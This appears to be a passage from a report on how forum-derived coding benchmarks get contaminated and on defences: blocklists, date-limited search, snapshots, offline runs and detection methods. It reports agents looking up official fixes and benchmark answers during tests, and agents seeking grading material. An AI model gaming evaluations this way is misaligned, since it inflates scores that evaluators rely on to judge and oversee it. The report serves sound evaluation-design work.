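A search can also bring up such pages by accident. Wang and colleagues noticed that many of the Stack Overflow posts and tutorials they retrieved for HumanEval discussed the same problem and could give away the answer. The posts raised GPT-4o's score to 91.5%, but library documentation raised it almost as much, to 90.9%, so leaked answers can't explain the whole gain. The builder of a benchmark made from forum threads must at least remove the original thread from the stored pages.

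Sorting pages by purpose takes judgement. Two researchers who independently labelled what dead links had been for reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, which is good but far from perfect agreement. One labelled the blog post with the full code as an example, and the other labelled it as supporting information.

When a question has test cases, the builder can check more objectively whether a linked page contains the solution by running the page's code with only the changes needed to fit the test's format. If the code passes, the thread belongs in a separate group when the builder reports how much the pages helped.

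## Keeping the original thread out of the model's search results

The first person to respond to a forum question had no accepted answer to look up. A model tested on the same question years later can search the web and find the original thread, including the accepted answer. Finding a test question or its answer on the web during the test is called search-time contamination.

Letting the model find the original thread is sometimes reasonable, because a programmer with the same problem today would be glad if an assistant found it. But the score then measures how well the assistant finds existing answers, and is weak evidence of how well it would handle problems that nobody has solved yet.

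### How a model finds the answer

The simplest way for a model to find the original thread is to search for the error message. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to fix a known bug in a software package for compressed files. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests in a row, and the last one opened the official fix. Eleven turns later, it submitted its own fix and cited that page. According to the paper, search engines index public GitHub issues within hours, and a function name or issue number is often enough to find the solution.

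Other sites also carry copies of whole threads, which Stack Overflow's licence allows, and bloggers retell the answers in their own words.

A model's search can also turn up the benchmark itself, because builders often publish their questions and reference answers so that others can repeat the test, and some print examples in their papers. Restricting access to the files helps only until someone with access uploads a copy.

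Finally, the question itself may contain the answer, because some askers edit their post to add the solution once they have it. A model given the latest version can then read the solution without searching. SWE-bench, whose problems come from GitHub issues, has a similar weakness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of a single combination of agent and model, in which 32.67% of the apparent successes on SWE-bench involved a leaked solution, for example through a comment or a link to the fix. A benchmark builder can keep the solution out of a forum question by using the version that existed before the first answer, then adding back any later edits that only clarify the question.

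### How often it happens

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) gives an early measurement of how often search agents retrieve the benchmark they are being tested on. It covers three Perplexity agents and three general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, on 0.99% to 4.15% of questions, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

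When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percentage points. If 3.4% of questions are affected, as on the hardest of the three benchmarks, the overall score falls by only about half a point. The check looked for the benchmark's name in Hugging Face addresses, so it missed copies elsewhere. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues think this may be because the agents' search tools could not read the site's previews.

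In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the content of pages as well as their addresses. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks and used a language model to judge whether each page the agent opened gave the answer to the question. The table shows how often pages did so, along with the agent's accuracy just before and just after it found an answer.

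| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found the answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 18% | 82% |
| Medbullets5op | 298 | 3.0% | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 8% | 90% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 8% | 48% |

The jump in accuracy looks larger than it is because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer. Leaving out the questions whose answers the agent found gives a fairer estimate, and lowers the final MedMCQA score from 87% to about 85%.

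The researchers report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. That figure seems to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions whose search results contained no suspicious web address. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers can account for at most two points of the four-point gap. Questions with and without suspicious addresses may also differ in difficulty.

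A high contamination rate does not always mean an inflated score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could answer almost all the questions without those pages.

The rates are much higher in coding, where agents routinely look things up on GitHub. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first ran models with web access on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family fetched the official fix in 312 of 439 attempts, or 71%. Anthropic's Claude did so in 4 of 445. Attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. The two groups may have contained different tasks, so the 25-point gap is only a rough estimate of the effect. Still, a ranking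 based on these runs would have partly measured how readily each model looks up the answer. Liu and Han discarded the runs and repeated the experiment offline.

*GameLogicBench* (2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software on tasks from public game projects, once with an open network and once without. Four of the five retrieved the original project's code, and all four scored higher with the network open. If the network made no difference, all four would score higher by chance about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive.

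Some models rarely look for existing answers. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) examined 24,000 attempts at coding tasks by base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Only 0.6% of the attempts tried to use the network, and 0.07% seemed to seek a reference solution. A test builder therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one model applies to another.

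None of these studies used forum threads. SWE-bench is the closest match because its problems are also public posts with public solutions. Threads may be even easier to find, since people write thread titles for search and the question and answer are usually on one page.

### Blocking sites

The most obvious defence is a list of addresses the model may not open. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the list the company used for Humanity's Last Exam. It blocks all of Hugging Face and several homework sites, as well as individual papers, a post on X and a single discussion on the forum Hacker News. Someone presumably had to find each of those individual pages, so a list like this will usually miss leaks that nobody has noticed.

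Anthropic later corrected several of the model's scores after improving its checks. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the new check flagged 11 unintended solutions by a team of agents. The company blocked the leaked pages and reran those problems, and eight of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Blocking too much is a bigger problem for programming questions than for academic ones. The blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam includes all of Qiita, a Japanese site where programmers share technical articles. Losing Qiita matters little on an academic exam, but a programmer might well need it. The list also matches fragments of addresses, so the fragment for Hugging Face's short address would block any site whose name ends in "hf.com".

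Blocking all of Stack Overflow would remove older threads that the person who first answered could have read. Blocking only the original thread would be fairer, but the same thread has several URLs, including short ones based on an answer's number. The benchmark's builder also has to find and block later duplicates, copies on other sites and the benchmark's own files. Han and colleagues recommend using several filters together because each one lets something through.

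### Limiting search by date

Some search engines can restrict results to pages from before a chosen date. A test builder could set that date to the day the question was posted, so that the model has access to roughly the same pages as the first responder.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested search-engine date filters on about 390 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They set the filter to the day each question opened and collected roughly 100 pages per question from Google and a similar number from DuckDuckGo. A language model then judged whether each page contained information from after that day.

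| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A model that reads five pages instead of 100 would see fewer leaks, so the rates per question are close to a worst case. Leaks strongly affect forecasts when a model does read them. The researchers scored forecasts on 93 questions with at least one answer-revealing page, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that gave major clues or the answer.

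El Lahib and colleagues found four causes. Site owners had updated old pages, sidebars on old pages showed recent headlines, some pages displayed the wrong date, and some recent timelines revealed the outcome by omitting an event.

The first cause is especially serious for forum threads, because a date limit can let in the page the builder most wants to exclude. If someone posts a question on 1 March and accepts an answer on 3 March, a search limited to pages from before 2 March may still return the thread, because the page dates from 1 March. The model then opens the current version and reads the accepted answer.

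Older questions are also at greater risk because people have had longer to update the pages. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. Many forum benchmarks use even older questions.

### Hiding pages that overlap with the question

WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions by browsing the web, was an early attempt to deal with the problem. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) took most of their questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and compared the model's answers with the highest-voted ones there. To stop the model from copying, they removed every search result and link that led to Reddit or Quora. They also replaced any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question, or with the reference answer if there was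 one, with an error message.

The second rule catches copies on sites that nobody thought to block. But it compares wording, and programming questions are a hard case for that. In an invented example, an asker wants to label everyone over 30 in a pandas table as "senior" and gets a warning that begins "A value is trying to be set on a copy". That phrase is exactly ten words long. The accepted answer tells them to select the rows and the column in a single step:

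`df.loc[df['age'] > 30, 'group'] = 'senior'`

The model then searches for the warning and finds three pages.

| Page | Ten words in common? | What the rule does | What the builder wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the thread on another site | Yes | Hides it | Hide it |
| A later blog post that retells the answer in new words and repeats the line of code | No | Shows it | Hide it |
| An older page of pandas documentation that quotes the warning and explains it | Yes, the warning | Hides it | Show it |

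The filter lets the blog post through even though it contains the solution, because the line of code is too short to count as a match. It has only six pieces when split at spaces, or seven words when punctuation is ignored. A translation of the thread would get through too. The filter removes the documentation, which a responder could have read and linked to, because the software prints the same warning for everyone and that warning appears in both the documentation and the thread.

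A builder can improve the rule by leaving error messages out of the comparison and checking separately for the answer's code. In the example, this would restore the documentation and catch the blog post, but it would miss a post that uses different variable names. Leaving out error messages also leaves almost nothing to compare when the question is little more than an error message.

Another option is to have a language model read each page and decide whether it gives away the answer. On one benchmark, the judge that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used caught 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms, though there were only about a dozen leaks. They used it to analyse finished runs. As a filter, it would have to check every page before the model under test saw it, and still distinguish a blog post that retells the thread from an older one that the responder could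 have used.

### Using a snapshot instead of the live web

A snapshot is a stored copy of web pages as they stood on a given date. The builder can search the whole collection for leaks before any model sees it, and every model gets the same pages. El Lahib and colleagues recommend snapshots over date-limited search, although they did not test snapshots.

A snapshot can still contain the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, an agent that seems to search a limited set of sources such as the medical database PubMed. On 100 MedQA questions, it never opened a page containing the answer. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, it opened such a page 78% of the time. A snapshot of Stack Overflow would have the same weakness unless the builder removed later duplicates as well as the original threads.

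How a model searches the snapshot also matters. El Lahib and colleagues describe a system that stores old pages but ranks them using live Google results. The model can read only the old text, but the order reflects what is relevant today. For a forum question, this might rank the page that the accepted answer made popular higher. A search tool that uses only the stored text avoids this.

Another weakness of a snapshot is that its builder decides in advance what the model can find. If the snapshot contains only pages that support the accepted answer, a model that looks for a different valid solution will find nothing. The snapshot should include many pages that the responder did not use, such as the full documentation of each library.

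There are also safety reasons to avoid the live web. Agents with network access have sought out material used to grade them, and *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes one such incident from July 2026. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted live internet access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, and OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that its frontier training now runs without live access. Anthropic acted because its models had behaved dangerously on real websites, not because of inflated scores. Neither change stops other people from testing the companies' models with live search, but a test builder inside a company with such a rule will need stored pages to test search.

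### Closing the remaining gaps

Because an agent with a command line can download pages even without a web search tool, Liu and Han blocked all network traffic except the connection to the model. This can break other things, so they had to install beforehand a search tool that one of their agent programs normally downloads the first time it needs it.

Testing the model offline also cuts it off from the asker's links and images. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts this loss in its coding tests, arguing that the risk of leaks outweighs the missing context. Test builders who use a snapshot can avoid this trade-off by storing the linked pages and images with the thread.

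The answer may also be on the test machine. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* forbids commands that show a code project's history, since later changes may include the fix, and marks an otherwise successful run as failed if its log contains such a command. For a forum question, the release notes of a newer library version could contain the solution.

Angulo and colleagues argue that a benchmark's builder cannot guarantee a test is free of this kind of contamination, because contamination depends on the model, its tools and its network access in each run. They recommend recording these conditions with every score and reading the logs afterwards. They also reject instructions such as "do not look up the answer" as a safeguard, because the test would then rely on the model obeying them.

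The most useful figure to record for a forum benchmark would be the share of runs in which the model opened the original thread or a copy of it. The builder can then remove those pages and rerun the affected questions, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp, to see how many the model can solve without them.

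## Threads the model saw in training

Blocking the original thread during a test does not help if the model already learned from it in training. Training contamination means that a test question or its answer was in the model's training data. Stack Overflow threads are especially likely to be in training data, because their licence allows copying and for years anyone could download the whole archive. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) describes the archive as one of the technical sources AI companies have used most. The companies rarely publish their training data, so a benchmark builder can't look up whether a thread is in it. Search logs don't help with this, because they only record the pages a model opened during the test.

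### The gap between old and new questions

StackUnseen starts in September 2023, when StackEval's questions end, so its threads are less likely to have been in a model's training data. Shah and colleagues graded both sets the same way. The table shows the share of acceptable replies for five of their 24 models.

| Model | StackEval | StackUnseen | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.5% | 83.0% | 12.5 |
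| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 76.3% | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 55.7% | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.5% | 47.9% | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.0% | 42.3% | 37.7 |

All 24 models scored lower on the newer questions, by 12.5 to 37.7 points. The StackUnseen scores are consistent with a set of 194 questions, so chance could move any one score by five to seven points, which is too little to explain most of the drops.

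Some of the fall would remain even if no model had ever seen a Stack Overflow thread, so it does not measure the share of StackEval that models had memorised.

### Why newer threads are harder anyway

New threads often concern new software. In one StackUnseen question, a form built in version 17 of Angular, a web framework, produced an error. The usual fix was to load Angular's forms module in a file called `app.module.ts`, but the asker explained that this file no longer exists in version 17. A model trained before that version came out will probably suggest the old fix or invent a new one. It fails because its training data didn't cover the new version, whether or not it has memorised older threads.

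Questions like this are common enough that StackUnseen has a separate label for those that depend on a software version. *From Competition to Collaboration* shows a similar pattern in widely viewed questions from July 2024 to July 2025. The questions whose text was hardest for a language model to predict concerned recent tools such as LangGraph, for building AI agents, and Ollama, for running models on one's own computer, while the most predictable ones covered basic computer science and everyday problems.

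The kind of question people post has also changed. Simin Li of Tulane University and a co-author studied about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. Programmers presumably took the easy questions to ChatGPT, so threads from 2024 would be harder than threads from 2019 even if the software had stayed the same.

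The grading may also add to the gap. The judge for StackUnseen was GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data probably included little about software from 2024. It was given the accepted answer, but it may have rejected correct replies that solved the problem in another way.

The results for Meta's Llama 3.1 models also count against memorisation as the main cause. The 8B, 70B and 405B versions lost 37.1, 32.3 and 28.6 points on new questions. Larger models can memorise more text word for word, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues note in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), so the largest model should have lost the most if memorised threads explained most of the gap. This is only indirect evidence, because a larger model is also better at working out answers to unfamiliar questions.

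*How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports* compares the Python libraries that models recommended on StackEval questions with those they recommended on 71 StackUnseen questions, and finds the two sets about equally popular and well maintained. The paper treats this as a sign that leaked data had little effect on its results. But a model can recommend a sensible library and still get the answer wrong, so the comparison is weak evidence about the gap in scores.

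### Replies that match the accepted answer

The most direct evidence that models memorise forum questions comes from StackRepoQA, the 2026 benchmark of questions about Java projects. Alebachew and colleagues split the questions by whether they were posted before or after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Two language models graded the replies from 1 to 10.

| Model | Cutoff used | Questions before cutoff | Questions after cutoff |
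|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 April 2024 | 6.59 | 5.44 |
| GPT-4o | 1 June 2024 | 6.97 | 5.97 |

Both drops are statistically significant. The researchers also found replies that nearly repeated the accepted answer. For one question about Ebean, a database tool, the model repeated the responder's instruction to replace the basic number type `int` with its object version `Integer`. For another, about the testing tool WireMock, it used the responder's phrase "Stateful Behaviour". Alebachew and colleagues conclude that high scores often come from reproducing Stack Overflow answers rather than from reasoning about the code.

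That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The five reported near-copies show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and some of them could have arisen without memorisation. Switching from `int` to `Integer` is the standard fix when a value may be missing, and "Stateful Behaviour" is the feature's name in WireMock's documentation. A copied mistake or an unusual variable name would be better evidence of memorisation.

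The dates have weaknesses too. The version of GPT-4o the researchers tested came out in May 2024, so its training data can't have run to 1 June. Thakur and colleagues, who built FreshStack, put its cutoff at October 2023. The "before" group therefore probably contains some questions GPT-4o had never seen, which would make the measured fall too small. The "after" group was probably also tiny. The researchers' data ended in April 2025, and only about 1% of Stack Overflow questions date from the year before that. If their sample of 482 questions was spread over time in the same way, about six would fall after Claude's cutoff.

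Alebachew and colleagues also let the models search each project's code. Claude's scores rose to 7.00 on the older questions and 5.68 on the newer ones, but the gap between them grew slightly, from 1.15 to 1.32. Access to the code did not make up for whatever the model lacked on newer questions, which could be the memorised thread or other information that the code doesn't contain, such as how a new feature is meant to work.

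### How to separate memory from new software

A builder can learn more by comparing two models. The earlier one, E, finished training before the new threads appeared, and the later one, L, finished training after them. Let S(E, old) be the earlier model's score on the old threads, and so on. Then

D = [S(E, old) − S(E, new)] − [S(L, old) − S(L, new)]

The earlier model's gap exists because it could have learned only from the old questions, and perhaps also because the new ones are harder. The later model could have learned from both, so its gap reflects only the difference in difficulty. Subtracting the later model's gap from the earlier model's leaves D, the benefit of having trained on material from the new period.

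In an invented example, the earlier model scores 80% on old threads and 50% on new ones, and the later model scores 88% and 76%. The gaps are 30 and 12 points, so the difference between them, D, is 18. About 12 points of the earlier model's gap come from the new questions being harder, and the other 18 come from the model not having seen the new threads in training.

D still mixes two benefits, because the later model may have memorised the threads or may simply have read the documentation of the new software. To tell them apart, the builder needs private questions about the same software that nobody has put online:

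R = S(L, new) − S(L, private)

If the later model scores 70% on the private questions, R is 6, so 6 of the 18 points come from recalling threads and the other 12 from knowing the software. Most programmers would consider those 12 points real ability.

These formulas assume that

- both models saw the old threads and benefited from them equally
- the later model saw the new threads and the earlier one did not
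- general progress between the two models raises scores on old and new questions by the same number of points
- the private questions are as hard as the public ones
- the judge, the instructions and the tools are the same in every run

Published scores show that the assumption about general progress fails easily. StackUnseen's 194 questions date from March to May 2024. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ran into April 2024. With GPT-4o as the earlier model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the later one, D = 27.3 − 13.2 = 14.1 points, which looks like a large benefit from exposure. But OpenAI gives o1-preview the same cutoff as GPT-4o. Using o1-preview as the later model gives D = 27.3 − 12.5 = 14.8 points, although the true value should be zero because neither model could have seen the new threads.

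The error arises because scores near 100% have less room to differ. A common remedy is to compare odds, the number of acceptable replies for each unacceptable one. GPT-4o's odds were 3.9 times as high on the old questions as on the new ones, compared with 4.3 times for o1-preview and 3.5 times for Llama 3.1 405B. By this measure, o1-preview no longer seems to do better on new questions than the other models, which weakens Shah and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models generalise better.

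Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest ratio of the 24 models, at 2.6. A model that had seen some of the new threads would have a low ratio, but with only 194 new questions, the difference between 3.9 and 2.6 could easily be chance. A builder who wants a firm answer would need to compare two versions of the same model, with different cutoffs and similar scores on old questions, on several hundred new threads.

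### Copies in other words

A model can also learn a thread's solution without seeing the thread, because bloggers repeat answers and other people post the same problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues studied the effect of such text in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for passages that pose the same task as a test question or supply the key idea for solving it. They found at least one such passage for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from the contest site CodeForces.

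The researchers then trained Olmo 3 further on versions of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The table shows its accuracy on MBPP and on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories.

| Extra training | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half | MuSR, trained half | MuSR, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
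| Reworded versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| Similar text on other problems | – | 48.8% | – | 65.3–68.6% |

Extra training on reworded versions of the questions raised scores on both benchmarks, even on questions whose reworded versions were left out. Training on text that only resembled the questions did not raise scores on either, and it lowered accuracy on a third benchmark, of logic puzzles, from 36.9% to 22.9%. A builder therefore needs to worry about whether a model has read another thread about the same pandas problem, not whether it has read a lot about pandas.

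The gains on MuSR mostly did not carry over to a different set of detective puzzles, though Olmo 3 did so badly on those that the comparison is weak. The reworded versions of MBPP also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have learned some general programming.

The extra training in that experiment was far more concentrated than what a model would normally see, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran another test with a realistic amount, four reworded versions of each question in every 10,000 training examples. Accuracy on the MuSR questions left out of training was 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. The effect on forum questions left out of training is probably smaller, because forum questions vary widely while MuSR's puzzles are much alike.

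### What the countermeasures achieve

One way to make a memorised thread less useful is to reword the question, as experts did for InfiBench-V. Spiesberger and colleagues' results on MBPP suggest that this helps only partly. Training on reworded text raised accuracy on the trained half by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for exact copies, and on MuSR the two worked about equally well. They reworded the training text rather than the test, but the result should still apply, since a model that has learned the solution can use it on a differently worded question. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that rewording tends to make a benchmark less useful and change its difficulty.

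Changing the problem, as DS-1000 often does, is a stronger safeguard because a model can't pass by copying the accepted answer, though it can still pass if it understands that answer well enough to adapt it. Benchmark builders can also compare a model's scores on the original and altered problems, but a drop measures memorisation only if the altered problem is no harder.

Writing new problems of the same kind avoids reusing the original text. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a study that built a private equivalent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found that accuracy fell by up to 13% for some popular model families. This kind of comparison takes a lot of work for forum questions because a programmer has to invent a realistic problem for each thread.

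Moving a problem to a new database, as in BIRD-CRITIC, also prevents a model from passing by copying the accepted answer from memory, because that answer refers to tables that don't exist in the test. But the model may still have learned from the thread that this kind of error calls for a certain fix. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, the original thread would count as a duplicate of the rebuilt task because it supplies the key idea.

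Another approach is to use threads that nobody has solved, so there is no accepted answer to memorise. Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions* describes a benchmark of 500 such questions from Stack Exchange. Software and people have to check every proposed solution, which makes grading slow, and only 52 of the questions are about technology.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose that test builders publish each question only as the internal numbers that a particular model computes while reading it. Other models could answer from a translated version of those numbers, but developers could not train on the numbers in the normal way. This might protect newly written questions, but it would do little for forum threads, whose text is already public.

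### Fresh questions and the shrinking supply

Testing a model on threads posted after its training is the most reliable protection, but it lasts only until the next model comes out. Shah and colleagues planned to update StackUnseen twice a year. They published it on ProLLM, their team's leaderboard, where *Coding Assistant* (2024) lists 300 questions from October 2023 to March 2024. ProLLM's *StackUnseen* (2024) lists the 194 later questions and gives its last update as 14 November 2024. The July 2025 study of library imports counted 494 questions, the sum of the two sets.

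No later batch of StackUnseen seems to have been made public. Current models have almost certainly trained on data from well after May 2024, so the benchmark's questions are no longer unseen. The old scores are still useful for comparing models from 2024, but a high score from a 2026 model would be hard to interpret.

Anyone who wanted to continue it would have far fewer threads to choose from. PPC Land gives these totals for new questions on Stack Overflow:

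| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports only 969 new questions in September 2026. The two sources differ for some months, with 1,076 and 1,705 questions for June 2026, so figures are best compared within a single source. Both sources' counts leave out deleted questions. Older months have had more time to lose questions this way, so the true fall is probably steeper than the counts show.

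At that rate, InfiBench's first selection rule would leave about 45 threads a month. A builder would need more than four months to collect a batch the size of StackUnseen's latest, even before removing any threads for quality. By then, some of the first questions might already be in a new model's training data.

Benchmark builders need new questions, but programmers increasingly ask those in private conversations with AI models. Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that the gloomier accounts of the site's future confuse a change in how people find knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. That may be right about the site's archive.

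### Detecting contamination

A test builder who can't avoid old threads might try to find out which ones a model has seen. Many detection methods check for signs that the model saw a text in training, such as unusually high confidence in its exact wording. These methods often need the probability the model gave to each word, which companies may not provide.

These methods work poorly on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues trained models on half the questions in several maths and science benchmarks, along with worked solutions, then checked whether ten detection methods could tell the two halves apart.

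When the researchers contaminated an ordinary model while teaching it to reason, its scores rose by an average of 8.8 points more than with clean training, and several methods detected the contamination. A short period of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, then hid much of the evidence, but the scores stayed inflated. When the researchers contaminated a model that could already reason, most methods did little better than guessing, because the model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never seen, so the two halves looked alike.

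Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, avoid the need for word probabilities by combining a model's replies with public records. Their method is for bug-fixing tasks taken from GitHub projects:

1. They look for pieces of code that occur several times in a project but rarely elsewhere, and that are hard to guess from what comes before.
2. They give the model the beginning of each piece and count how often it produces the exact continuation. Many matches suggest that the project was in its training data.
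3. They check whether the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training cutoff. If the code has changed, they may run the task's tests to see whether it does the same thing.

The researchers tested the method on three open models whose training data is public. Its AUC was about 0.9, meaning it rated a contaminated task as more suspicious than a clean one about 90% of the time. They then removed suspect tasks from two well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. On tasks of medium difficulty, the success rates of the ten leading entries fell by more than 20% of their original value. The drop was 40% for systems from 2023 and 5% for those from 2025, which Wu and colleagues see as a sign that newer models generalise better. The remaining tasks may have been harder for other reasons, in which case the fall overstates the effect of contamination.

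The method would need changes to work on forum threads. A thread usually has no distinctive code that recurs many times, so there are fewer places to test whether the model has seen the text. The record-checking step is easier to adapt because Stack Overflow keeps the date of every post and edit. A test builder can use these dates to check whether the accepted answer existed before the training cutoff, but not whether the company included it in the training data.

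Developers could instead remove test questions before training, but the usual filters look for matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the reworded duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Even exact copies can remain. The researchers found at least 49.5% of the logic puzzle benchmark in Olmo 3's training data, which Olmo 3's makers have since corrected.

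For a forum benchmark, thread dates are more practical than any of these detectors. Alebachew and colleagues recommend that all such studies compare scores before and after each model's cutoff. A builder can do this with the threads they already have, but should take the cutoff from the documentation for the exact model version being tested. Threads posted shortly before the cutoff need care, because their accepted answers may have been posted after it.
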